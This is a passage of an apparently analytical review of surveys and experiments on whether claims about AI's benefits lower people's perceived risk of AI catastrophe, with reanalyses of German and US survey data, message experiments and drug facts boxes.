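Pachur and colleagues tested recall and feeling as competing explanations. In their first study, 33 students compared 24 types of cancer. In the second, students judged a more varied set of causes of death. The researchers asked students how many of their family, friends and acquaintances had died from each cause, and how much dread it evoked.

Overall, the number of deaths students could recall predicted their judgments best. Recall was also a more accurate guide than dread to which causes killed more people. Cases they had heard about in the media played a negligible role. Dread did better when students judged "risk" or said how much public money the authorities should spend to save a life. Some students seemed to combine dread with recall.

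This study only measured what people recalled and felt, but Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to change both. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, from Alzheimer's disease to house fires. For each cause, he randomly chose whether to ask participants to recall two or eight people they knew of who had died from it, and whether to show them an upsetting picture, such as one of a car crash.

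When asked for eight deaths, participants gave a median estimate of 30,000 Americans dying from the cause each year, compared with 25,000 when asked for two. They also wanted to spend more public money on saving a single life when asked for eight (a median of 50,000, compared with 40,000). The pictures had no significant effect on either answer.

However, the pictures were not a strong test of whether feeling affects judgments of risk, because they barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), people rated their feelings about a cause of death at 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without one. They already felt bad about stomach cancer, and a photograph could hardly make them feel worse. The experiment shows that recall can affect judgments of risk, but it doesn't rule out an effect of feeling.

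It is also unclear how much recalling people mattered. In about 63% of cases, participants could not think of anybody who had died from the cause. They may also have taken a request for eight names as a hint that such deaths are common. If the hint explained the whole effect, it should also have raised estimates among participants who could think of nobody, but Efendić found no significant effect in that group.

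He then tested whether recalling more deaths makes people feel worse, and whether feeling worse in turn raises their estimate of the risk. The data fitted this sequence, but the confidence interval for the indirect effect on estimated deaths (0.001 to 0.017) only just excluded zero, and he says the result needs confirmation. If it is right, recall and feeling are two steps in one process rather than rival explanations.

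Neither study included questions about benefits, so neither tested whether a speech about cures makes people less likely to think of examples of harm. In these studies, the best predictor of people's judgments was the number of cases they could recall among people they knew. Nobody knows someone who died in an AI catastrophe, so that number would be zero for every listener, both before and after the speech. Pachur and colleagues found signs that people rely on their feelings when they can't recall a case, but Efendić looked for this too and did not find it.

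People do have examples of the more everyday harms of AI, such as a wrong answer from a chatbot or a friend who lost work. A speech about cures could stop people from thinking of these examples.

### When the inference is a mistake

Whether the listener has made a mistake depends partly on which explanation is right. If they gave a net evaluation of AI, the mistake is made by anyone who interprets their lower rating as an estimate of danger. If a pleasant image lowered their estimate, they have probably made a mistake, because the image is irrelevant to whether AI might escape human control. If the speech increased their trust, the reliability of their new estimate depends on how good their reason is for trusting the speaker to prevent a catastrophe.

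For the reasonable inference, Bayes' rule gives a more exact test. The odds of harm after hearing a claim are

odds before × (chance of hearing the claim if the thing is harmful) / (chance of hearing it if the thing is safe).

Suppose a patient thinks that 20% of the drugs under development for a disease would cause serious harm, so the odds that any one of them is harmful are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The patient then hears that doctors are using one of these drugs to cure the disease. If 60% of the safe drugs get that far but only 3% of the harmful ones do, because regulators stop the rest, the new odds of harm are 0.25 × 3/60 = 0.0125, or a chance of about 1.2%. The patient has good reason to be reassured, even though the claim was only about benefit.

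A patient has reason to believe a drug is safe if regulators have approved it. Learning that the approved drug is more effective than they thought gives them no further reason to believe it is safe. It might even be a reason for caution, since regulators accept worse side effects from a drug that cures a fatal cancer than from a hay fever tablet.

Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then hears the forecast about Alzheimer's. If AI companies would make that forecast just as readily whether their future systems were dangerous or safe, the two chances in the formula are equal and the estimate should stay at 10%. To lower it to about 5%, the listener would have to believe that the forecast was half as likely if a catastrophe was coming as it would be otherwise. That belief is hard to justify for a system that nobody has built or tested.

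Testing is also much less informative about harms that nobody has observed. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them suffers a particular injury, we can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one user in 1,000. An injury that affects one user in 10,000 would not appear in about 74% of such trials. Doctors might still discover it once millions of people were taking the drug, and regulators could then withdraw the drug.

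For a catastrophe that would affect everybody, there is only one world to observe, as if a drug trial had a single patient. Suppose the world has gone five years without one. Even if the true risk were 45% a year, the chance of getting through all five years would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. By the standard used for the drug trial, five safe years rule out only yearly risks above about 45%. They may rule out even less, because the calculation assumes the risk is the same every year, while companies keep releasing more capable systems.

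A listener can still learn something about smaller risks. If the AI that helps with Alzheimer's is a diagnostic tool that hospitals have tried on thousands of patients, the listener can reasonably worry less about misdiagnosis. Someone who rated AI's risk at 7 with both misdiagnosis and human extinction in mind could then sensibly lower the rating to 6 without becoming any less worried about extinction.

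## Surveys about AI

Two large surveys published in 2025 are both compatible with a weak inverse relationship between people's answers to a single question about AI's risk and a single question about its benefit, after allowing for differences in what the surveys measured. Without that allowance, their results seem to conflict. In Germany, the correlation across people between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64. In the United States, about as many people rated both AI's risks and its benefits high as one would expect if the two ratings were unrelated.

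### Seventy-one things AI might do

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI*, compared the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI researchers, most of them from Germany. Each participant read 15 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. These are some of the averages:

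| In ten years, AI … | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Researchers: risk | Researchers: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 5 | 31 | −19 | 61 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 32 | 5 | 54 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 49 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | −24 | 44 | −33 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | −29 | 31 | −76 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | −27 | 78 | −62 |
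| **Average of all 71** | 35 | −5 | 19 | 15 |

The public gave some strange ratings. They considered the destruction of humanity less of a personal risk than AI making decisions about hiring and promotion (58), perhaps because they thought it less likely. They also rated humanity's destruction as slightly more useful than AI creating valuable works of art (−38). The median participant finished the survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that it captured emotional reactions more than careful assessments.

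*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) compared people by averaging each participant's 15 risk ratings and 15 benefit ratings. The correlation between these averages was −0.64 among the public (95% confidence interval −0.67 to −0.60) and −0.30 among the researchers (−0.45 to −0.12). The intervals do not overlap, so the relationship was clearly weaker among the researchers. These figures come from the August 2025 preprint of the study, which *AI & Society* published in April 2026.

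The correlation across the 71 statements was about the same in both groups, −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the researchers. It is less informative because many of the statements describe outcomes that are good or bad by definition. People can rate "improves our health" as more useful and less risky than "destroys humanity" without relying on a mental shortcut.

### What could produce the German result

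Part of the correlation across people could result from the survey's design. A participant assigned by chance to statements about health and medical diagnosis would give higher benefit ratings and lower risk ratings than one assigned to statements about warfare and crime, even if the two agreed about every statement.

The published averages make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Among the public, the averages for the 71 statements had a standard deviation of 19 points for risk and 20 for benefit. With 15 statements each, the luck of the draw would shift a participant's average risk rating by about 4.4 points and their average benefit rating by about 4.6. People's averages actually varied much more than this, with standard deviations of about 31 and 32 points, judging by the significance tests that Brauner and colleagues report. The random mix therefore contributes about

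−0.52 × (4.4/31) × (4.6/32) = −0.01

to the public's correlation of −0.64. The researchers distinguished more sharply between good and bad developments, so the mix matters more for them. If their personal averages varied as much as the public's, it would contribute about −0.03 of their −0.30.

Some people tick the same side of every scale, and the effect of this habit is harder to rule out. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper about the same German participants, describes a risk scale that starts at "low-risk" and a benefit scale that starts at "useful". With that layout, anyone who always ticked the same side would make the correlation more negative. In the 2025 preprint, the benefit scale starts at "useless", which would have the opposite effect. The data are public, so another researcher could check how many people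 answered this way.

Age and self-rated preparedness to use AI explain little of the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Older participants saw more risk (r = 0.20) and less benefit (r = −0.18), while participants who considered themselves better prepared saw less risk (r = −0.18) and more benefit (r = 0.27). Multiplying the two correlations for each factor gives the correlation between risk and benefit that it would produce alone, which is about −0.04 for age and −0.05 for preparedness.

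People's overall opinion of the developments accounts for much more. Among the public, the overall positive-or-negative rating correlated at −0.75 with risk and +0.87 with benefit. If overall opinion were the only link between risk and benefit, their correlation would be −0.75 × 0.87 = −0.65. The actual figure was −0.64. For the researchers, the same calculation gives −0.42 × 0.71 = −0.30, which matches the actual figure.

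Both the affect heuristic and net evaluations predict this pattern, and the numbers again don't show whether people's overall opinion shaped the two ratings or resulted from them. Brauner and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people adjust their ratings to avoid holding mixed views.

But there was also some sign that people who expect AI to become more capable see both more risk and more benefit in it. Members of the public who thought the developments were more likely tended to rate them as both riskier (r = 0.21) and more useful (r = 0.14). Holding these expectations constant makes the inverse relationship between risk and usefulness slightly stronger, at −0.69 for the public and −0.39 for the researchers.

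### Pew's two questions

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report a survey of 5,023 American adults that the polling organization Pew Research Center carried out in June 2025. It asked people to rate the benefits of AI "for society as a whole" and, separately, its risks. The order of the two questions was random. Pew Research Center (2025) gives the full range of answers:

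| Rating | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6% | 25% |
| High | 19% | 32% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% |
| Low | 12% | 4% |
| Very low | 7% | 1% |
| Not sure | 15% | 11% |

In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% of respondents rated the risks of AI as high or very high, 25% rated the benefits that way, and 15% did both. If the two ratings were unrelated, the expected share giving both ratings would be 0.57 × 0.25, or about 14%. If the ratings had a correlation of −0.64 and people's underlying opinions followed bell curves, the expected share would be only about 6%.

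This comparison ignores the people who were unsure. Suppose the same 15% of the sample had no clear answer to either question. Everyone who gave a high rating would then be among the other 85%, and the share expected to rate both high by chance would be

0.57 × 0.25 / 0.85 = 0.17, or 17% of the whole sample.

The actual 15% is a little lower. On the bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to a correlation of about −0.16, or about +0.06 without the adjustment. Rounding in the published percentages could move either figure by about 0.05. A full table of how people at each benefit rating answered the risk question would settle the matter, but Pew does not appear to have published one.

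### How both surveys can be right

Most of the gap between −0.64 and roughly zero probably comes from averaging. A person's answer to one question depends partly on their general view of AI, but also on the particular topic, how they read the question and how carefully they answer. Much of the variation from these other factors cancels out when 15 answers are averaged.

Individual ratings in the German survey had a standard deviation of about 56 points for risk and 59 for benefit, compared with about 31 and 32 for the personal averages. If people's general view of AI were all that connected the two ratings, the correlation between one risk rating and one benefit rating of the same development would be about

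−0.64 × (31/56) × (32/59) = −0.19.

That is close to the adjusted American figure of −0.16. The German figure for single ratings would be stronger than −0.19 if people also linked the risk and benefit of each development, for example by deciding that self-driving cars are both dangerous and pointless.

Pew's result therefore doesn't show that Americans' opinions about AI's risks and benefits are unrelated, because measuring each opinion with a single question is imprecise and can hide a moderate relationship. The German −0.64 also doesn't mean that we could accurately predict how someone will answer a question about AI's risks from how beneficial they think AI is.

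The questions may also have led people to think about AI differently. Germans rated the risk to themselves from one development at a time, whereas Americans rated AI's effect on society as a whole. Someone who expects AI to transform society has a reason to rate both its benefits and its risks high, but that reason applies less to a single development, such as an AI that writes news articles.

### The reasons people gave

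Pew also asked some participants to explain their ratings in their own words. Among those who rated AI's benefits as low, the most common type of reason, given by 32%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Others mentioned job losses, criminal uses or a loss of human control. These are all harms, though the question was about benefits, so at least some people seem to have weighed AI's harms against its benefits when rating the benefits. This fits the earlier finding that texts about a technology's risks have a large effect on how beneficial people think it is.

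Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as low to explain why, but there were only 119 of them and Pew considered the group too small to analyse. Their answers would be the most direct survey evidence on whether people treat benefits as a reason to think AI is safe, because they would show whether any of them explained their low rating by saying that AI is useful.

The other explanations for these ratings were seldom about cures or catastrophe. Among people who rated the risks as high, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, and 17% mentioned human control of AI, including 9% who wrote about AI taking over. Among those who rated the benefits as high, 41% mentioned efficiency and only 13% mentioned health, medicine or scientific research.

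### Newer surveys

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, report a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. It asked separately how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, with five possible answers to each question. The share choosing one of the top two answers varied between groups:

| Group | Risky for society | Beneficial for society |
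|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| Men | 45.1% | 29.8% |
| Women | 51.0% | 22.2% |
| Aged 18–25 | 57.4% | 23.6% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| Low regard for science | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| High regard for science | 48.4% | 36.6% |

The totals are close to Pew's, but the report doesn't include a correlation or the share of people who rated both risk and benefit high. Women saw more risk and less benefit than men, which fits the inverse pattern. The age results don't fit it, because the oldest group was the least likely to see AI as very risky and also the least likely to see it as very beneficial. This differs from the German finding that older people saw more risk.

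The last two rows help show whether trust explains the inverse relationship. "Regard for science" combines trust in science, deference to scientists and confidence that science benefits society. People with high regard for science were twice as likely as those with low regard to see AI as very beneficial, but only 4.5 percentage points less likely to see it as very risky. If this kind of trust explained the inverse relationship, the difference in perceived risk would probably be larger. Trust in AI companies might have a different effect.

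Most Americans in the survey saw AI as both risky and beneficial. About 86% thought it would be at least somewhat risky for society, and 75% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial. These figures add up to 161%, so at least 61% of the sample must have given both answers. There could still be an inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, since the people who saw the most benefit could have seen less risk than others did. *Whose AI?* (2022), an earlier study that grouped people by their views of AI, also found one group that saw moderate risks and moderate benefits, and another that saw little of either.

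Some newer survey questions can't show how people's expectations of AI's benefits and harms are related. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. People who expect both great benefits and great harms have to combine them into one overall answer.

### Extinction and loss of control

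Nobody appears to have published the survey result most relevant to arguments about catastrophe, which is how the same people's beliefs about AI's benefits correlate with the probability they give to extinction or loss of control. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, covered the benefits, risks and probabilities of advanced AI, so its data might show this correlation.

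The German data could also provide an estimate. Brauner and colleagues drew 15 of the 71 statements for each person, so about 232 of the 1100 members of the public should have rated how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Each of them also rated the usefulness of 14 other developments. A researcher could test whether people who rated the beneficial ones, such as medical diagnosis, as more useful thought destruction less likely. A sample of 232 would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as about −0.18.

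This test would use people's ratings of likelihood, which avoids having to work out what they mean by "risky". On a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), the public's average for the destruction of humanity was −20 and the researchers' was −76. For AI escaping human control, the averages were +18 and −24. The researchers thought both outcomes less likely than the public did, and they also saw more benefit in AI generally. This is the inverse pattern again, but between two groups that differ in what they know about AI and in how much their careers depend on it.

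## Experiments with messages about AI benefits

Since 2020, about 32,000 people have taken part in experiments in which researchers gave good news about AI or robots to some participants, chosen at random. Unlike surveys, such experiments can show whether hearing about AI's benefits makes people think catastrophe is less likely. One team collected the data needed to answer that question but didn't report the result in its article. The other experiments mostly measured something else, such as support for AI or for regulation.

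### The ideal test

The ideal test would randomly divide people into at least two groups. One would read only about AI's benefits, perhaps that it will cure Alzheimer's disease, with nothing about testing, accidents or human control. Another would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate the chance of a clearly described catastrophe, such as AI causing human extinction by 2050. If the first group's estimates were lower by more than chance could explain, the text about benefits would be the cause.

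The message used in an experiment has to leave out safety claims, which real messages often include. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarizes research that identified four narratives about AI. According to one, the benefits of solving global problems outweigh the risks, which are minimal. Someone who worried less after hearing this might just have believed the claim that the risks are minimal.

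Participants would also need to rate AI's benefits and say whether they support going ahead with it. If the text did not make AI seem more beneficial, there would be no change in perceived benefit that could affect perceived risk, as in the British experiment with vaccine texts. If it raised perceived benefit and support but did not change the estimates of catastrophe, readers would be reasoning in line with the threshold formula. Their estimates might even rise, because an AI that can cure Alzheimer's would be very capable and could therefore seem more dangerous.

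Two more groups would help. One would read a neutral text about AI, in case thinking about the subject for a few minutes is enough to change people's estimates. The other would read a direct argument that AI is safe. If neither that argument nor the benefits text had an effect, the estimates may be hard to change, and the result would be only weak evidence that people don't infer safety from benefits.

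In the experiments on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, one estimate put the effect of good news, compared with no news, at 0.24 points on a ten-point risk scale. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. An experiment with messages about AI benefits would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

### A missing comparison

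Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came closest to testing this. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's beneficial capabilities, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

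In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits separately. They said how capable AI was of producing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The question about likelihood is the most useful here because it leaves people less room to weigh benefits against risks in their answers.

Answers to the capability question would be harder to interpret. Respondents judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so someone impressed by headlines about AI's abilities could sensibly give a higher answer without expecting a disaster.

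The article's text doesn't report how the positive headlines affected these ratings of existential risk. A chart plots the average ratings of all four groups, but Hoes and Gilardi were studying whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, and they report only the effects of the warnings. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, mentions the positive headlines but not their effect. The article's appendix may include it, and another researcher could calculate it from the data, which are publicly archived in the Harvard Dataverse.

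The published figures allow a rough estimate of the experiment's precision. On the ten-point capability scale, the existential headlines raised the rating of existential risk by 0.31 points, with a p-value of 0.04, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. If the comparison for the positive headlines is equally precise, the experiment had about a 90% chance of detecting a fall of 0.48 points, the gap between readers of the high-benefit and low-benefit texts about older technologies. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall of 0.24 points.

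Hoes and Gilardi had also preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, one would still expect three or four of those tests to be significant at the 5% level by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.25, and the same correction could make a small effect of the positive headlines non-significant.

The results for the warnings partly test the affect heuristic. If frightening headlines make people feel worse about AI in general, they should raise concern about present harms as well as extinction. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They raised its perceived capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 and 0.12, though the 0.12 increase was not significant after correction. Results for the likelihood and impact of immediate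 harms were mixed. A general bad feeling about AI may have contributed, but people did not rate everything about AI as worse.

### Support for AI after good news

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a one-sentence message about AI's benefits in a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT was released. One group read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 in this group and 2.50 among people who read neither this message nor a warning, a difference that was not significant. Even a large effect would have been hard to interpret, because the message itself mentioned safety and the questions were only about support.

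A longer text had a clearer effect in a May 2024 experiment with 3,165 American adults. One group read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read a similar article about AI's risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI that everyone saw. These were the effects on seven-point scales, compared with the control group:

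| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a positive impact on jobs, health care and other areas? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | No significant fall | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant effect | +0.31 |

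(The published article gives identical figures for the second and third questions, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The second question can't reveal spillover because it combines the two judgments that the hypothesis is about. A reader who comes to see AI as one point more beneficial but just as risky should move towards saying that the benefits outweigh the risks. So should a reader who comes to see it as one point less risky but no more beneficial, and the researchers could not tell the two readers apart.

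The last two rows are more informative, because someone who has come to think AI is less dangerous has less reason to want regulation, or to want scientists to understand every problem first. People who read about the benefits became more supportive of AI's development, but there was no clear sign that they became less cautious. We would expect this if they had raised their estimate of the benefits and left their estimate of the danger unchanged. This evidence is indirect, though, since people want regulation for many reasons besides fear of catastrophe.

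The comparison with the control group also has a flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so more of its hasty participants may have stayed in. An attention check for everyone would have caught some of them, but probably not all.

In a larger experiment, an optimistic message did slightly reduce demand for political action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who promised that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on these technologies. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, while a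 pessimistic one raised it by 6.7.

Readers of the optimistic statement were also 2.9 points less likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. But a promise of new jobs directly addresses worries about lost ones, so this doesn't show that a benefit claim made an unrelated harm seem less likely. The effect on policy views was inconsistent. When people chose among specific policies, readers of each of the three statements, including a balanced one, were slightly more likely than the control group to favour regulation.

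### Managers who already liked AI

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived risk and perceived benefit separately and had a good control group. In November 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three roughly two-minute videos. One summarized research on how much AI raises productivity, another covered evidence that AI displaces workers, and a neutral one described the main AI companies and their products.

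In a pilot, the control group watched a video about the history of AI. The researchers worried that this might itself make AI look productive, so they replaced it with a neutral video of facts such as where the companies have their headquarters.

The productivity video changed perceived risks very little, but this is only weak evidence against spillover because it hardly changed perceived benefits either. In the experiments on older technologies, perceived risk fell by about 0.2 points for each point that perceived benefit rose. At that rate, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in perceived benefit would lower perceived risk by 0.02 standard deviations, far too little for this study to detect.

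The managers probably already knew about most of the benefits. Before watching a video, more than 70% had a positive view of AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week. Among managers whose teams used AI less, the productivity video increased willingness to argue for AI at work by about 0.2 standard deviations. A test for spillover would be more informative in this group, because the video changed at least some of their opinions.

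The video about job losses had much larger effects. It raised perceived risks, lowered perceived benefits, and reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations. Merritt and colleagues attribute nearly 40% of that reduction to the fall in perceived benefits and another 30% to the rise in perceived risks. Some of the fall in perceived benefits may be reasonable, as with the texts about the risks of older technologies, because a manager who cares about employees could count lost jobs against AI's overall benefit.

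### Energy savings and the fate of humanity

Good news about AI can change opinions about one of its effects without clearly changing opinions about AI as a whole. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 American adults for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read that AI can cut energy use, particularly in buildings, some read that AI uses enormous amounts of energy, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how AI would affect the environment, on a scale from −100 to +100, and how it would affect their own life, their work and humanity.

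The good news raised ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points. Ratings of its effect on humanity rose by only 1.8 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57). The bad news lowered the environmental rating by 29.4 points and the humanity rating by 10.5 points. Both drops were significant.

These results don't establish that bad news about AI affects other judgments while good news does not. For each point of change in the environmental rating, the rating for humanity changed by 10.5/29.4 = 0.36 points after bad news and 1.8/20.5 = 0.09 points after good news. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −4.5 to +8.1 for the 1.8-point rise. That interval includes the rise of about 7.3 points we would expect if the ratio had been the same as for bad news. The two messages also differed in scope, as Brodeur and colleagues point out. The good news was mostly about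 buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general.

One result does suggest that good news about one use of AI improved attitudes to another. People who read about energy savings were more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription (by 8.0 points, p = 0.021), although chatbots are unrelated to office heating. Brodeur and colleagues think consumers may treat different kinds of AI as one thing. If so, news about a medical AI could affect how people judge the AI systems that might escape human control. But the same readers didn't plan to use AI more, so the finding needs to be replicated.

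Answering the question about humanity also requires weighing benefits against harms, so even a clear rise would not have shown that people thought catastrophe was less likely.

### Robots and workplace accidents

In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) asked participants separately about the risks and benefits of industrial robots that work alongside people. The 1,151 participants matched the German working population in age and gender. Each read one short newspaper article, positive or negative, about how robots affect jobs, workers' autonomy or workplace safety.

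Robots' perceived safety averaged 61.4% after a positive article and 55.8% after a negative one, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Perceived benefit was only 2.0 points higher after a positive article. The safety averages are labelled "perceived risks", but the answers to the individual questions produce these figures only if a higher score means *safer*.

Perceived safety changed more than perceived benefit, which would be odd if people were inferring safety from benefit. The content of the articles is a better explanation. One positive article said robots could reduce severe injuries by 30%, and another said fears of job losses were unfounded, so both claimed that a particular harm was unlikely. Only the article on autonomy, in which robots take over monotonous tasks and leave people the creative ones, was mainly about a benefit.

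The statistics partly support this explanation. The effect of positive and negative articles depended on the topic for perceived risk but not for perceived benefit. But only a third of participants read about safety, so the safety articles alone would have needed a gap of about 17 points to produce the whole 5.6-point difference. That is nearly a standard deviation, so the other topics may have contributed too. Because everyone read either good or bad news, the study can't show whether the positive articles reassured people or the negative ones alarmed them.

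The labelling problem also seems to reverse one of the paper's main conclusions, that after a negative article, high perceived risk weakens the appeal of benefits. With S for perceived safety and B for perceived benefit, both from 0 to 1, the fitted equation for how much people value the robots is

−0.091 + 0.687S + 0.630B − 0.324SB.

At the average safety score of 0.558 and benefit score of 0.628, the equation gives 0.57, which matches the average value that participants reported. The coefficient for risk is negative in the paper's main text, but that sign would give a value below zero, which is impossible on this scale.

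Raising B by one unit adds 0.630 − 0.324S, which is about 0.57 when S is 0.2 and 0.37 when S is 0.8. Benefits therefore had a larger effect among people who thought the robots were unsafe. A benefit claim could increase support among worried people without reducing their worry.

### Who makes the claim

When the head of an AI company promises cures, people might be reassured because they trust the speaker, or they might not be because they suspect a sales pitch. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attributes the same claim about AI's benefits to a company for some readers and to an independent scientist for others, or that tells only some readers how the speaker would profit.

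Brodeur and colleagues presented messages from either a scientist or a journalist. Good news raised the environmental rating by 20.4 points when it came from the scientist and by 20.7 points when it came from the journalist. Neither speaker was selling AI, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to claims from AI companies.

Newer experiments have looked at messages about risk. Zhang's (2026) dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* contains the answers of 635 Chinese adults who took part in an experiment in April 2026. The experiment varied the source of information about AI risk (AI companies, scientists, governments or one of three others) and measured trust in AI and fear of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that measured people's opinions before and after they read a briefing packet.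 It also used material about risks, but its main question was whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views.

Either design would work for benefit claims with little change, and varying the source would help to test whether trust explains any spillover.

### How close the experiments come

The experiments meet the main requirements of the ideal test to very different degrees:

| Experiment | Good news contained only benefit claims | Group without good or bad news | Risk rated separately | Asked about catastrophe |
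|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merritt and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mock news article, 2024 | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bingaman and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brauner and colleagues | One article of three | No | Yes | No |

The published results neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, because they are compatible both with no spillover and with the modest spillover found for older technologies. At the rate for older technologies, 0.2 points of risk per point of benefit, the 20.5-point rise in Brodeur and colleagues' environmental rating would correspond to a change of about 4 points in the rating for humanity. Their confidence interval for the change in that rating includes both 4 and zero.

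The experiments suggest that good news about AI is less persuasive than bad news. The mock article on risks had about two or three times the effect of the one on benefits, and a pessimistic politician's statement changed demand for intervention more than twice as much as an optimistic one's. Among managers, only the bad news had a clear average effect. The good and bad messages may not have been equally strong, but the same pattern appeared with articles, political statements and videos. If good news has only a small effect on the opinions it addresses, it probably has an even smaller effect on estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which it doesn't mention.

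Where good news did increase support for AI, the threshold formula can explain the increase without any change in perceived risk.

The quickest way to learn more would be to use Hoes and Gilardi's data to calculate the missing comparison between people who read the positive headlines and the control group. If both groups rated an existential catastrophe about equally likely, the confidence interval for the difference would probably extend about 0.3 points either side of zero. A half-point fall in the rating would then be unlikely, but a quarter-point fall would still be possible.

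## Message formats that might keep the judgments apart

No published trial seems to have tested whether a message format can stop claims about AI's benefits from lowering people's estimates of catastrophic risk. The closest research comes from medicine, where researchers have compared many ways of describing a drug's possible benefits and harms. They mostly measured how well people understood the information or which treatment they chose. A few results do concern spillover between judgments of benefit and harm, and they suggest that showing people both sides is not enough to prevent it.

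A proper test of a format needs four groups. Two would read an ordinary paragraph, with one group reading about a large benefit and the other about a small one. The other two would read the same facts in the new format. Suppose the larger benefit lowers perceived risk by 0.48 points in the ordinary paragraph, as it did in the replication with older technologies, but by only 0.10 points in the new format. The new format has removed 0.38 points of spillover. If a format made everybody rate the risk one point higher, it would remove no spillover, because the difference between the large-benefit and small-benefit groups would stay the same.

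If ratings varied as much as in that replication, the experiment would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a format that removed all of the spillover, and about 6,300 to have the same chance of detecting one that removed half.

### Tables with numbers

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta. Its two columns compare people who took the drug, who fell asleep in 30 minutes, with people who unknowingly took a sugar pill, who needed 45.

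Because the box gives the harms their own numbers, readers can look up how dangerous the drug is. This should make them less likely to judge the danger from a good feeling about the drug (the affect heuristic) or from an overall verdict on it (a net evaluation).

The box helps people understand benefits. In a trial that Dartmouth Medicine describes, 72% of people who saw a box for the heart drug Concor correctily identified how much it reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of a control group, 65% of whom overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported an experiment in which exaggerated images in drug advertisements led people to overestimate how well the drug worked. Adding figures for the benefit sometimes counteracted the images.

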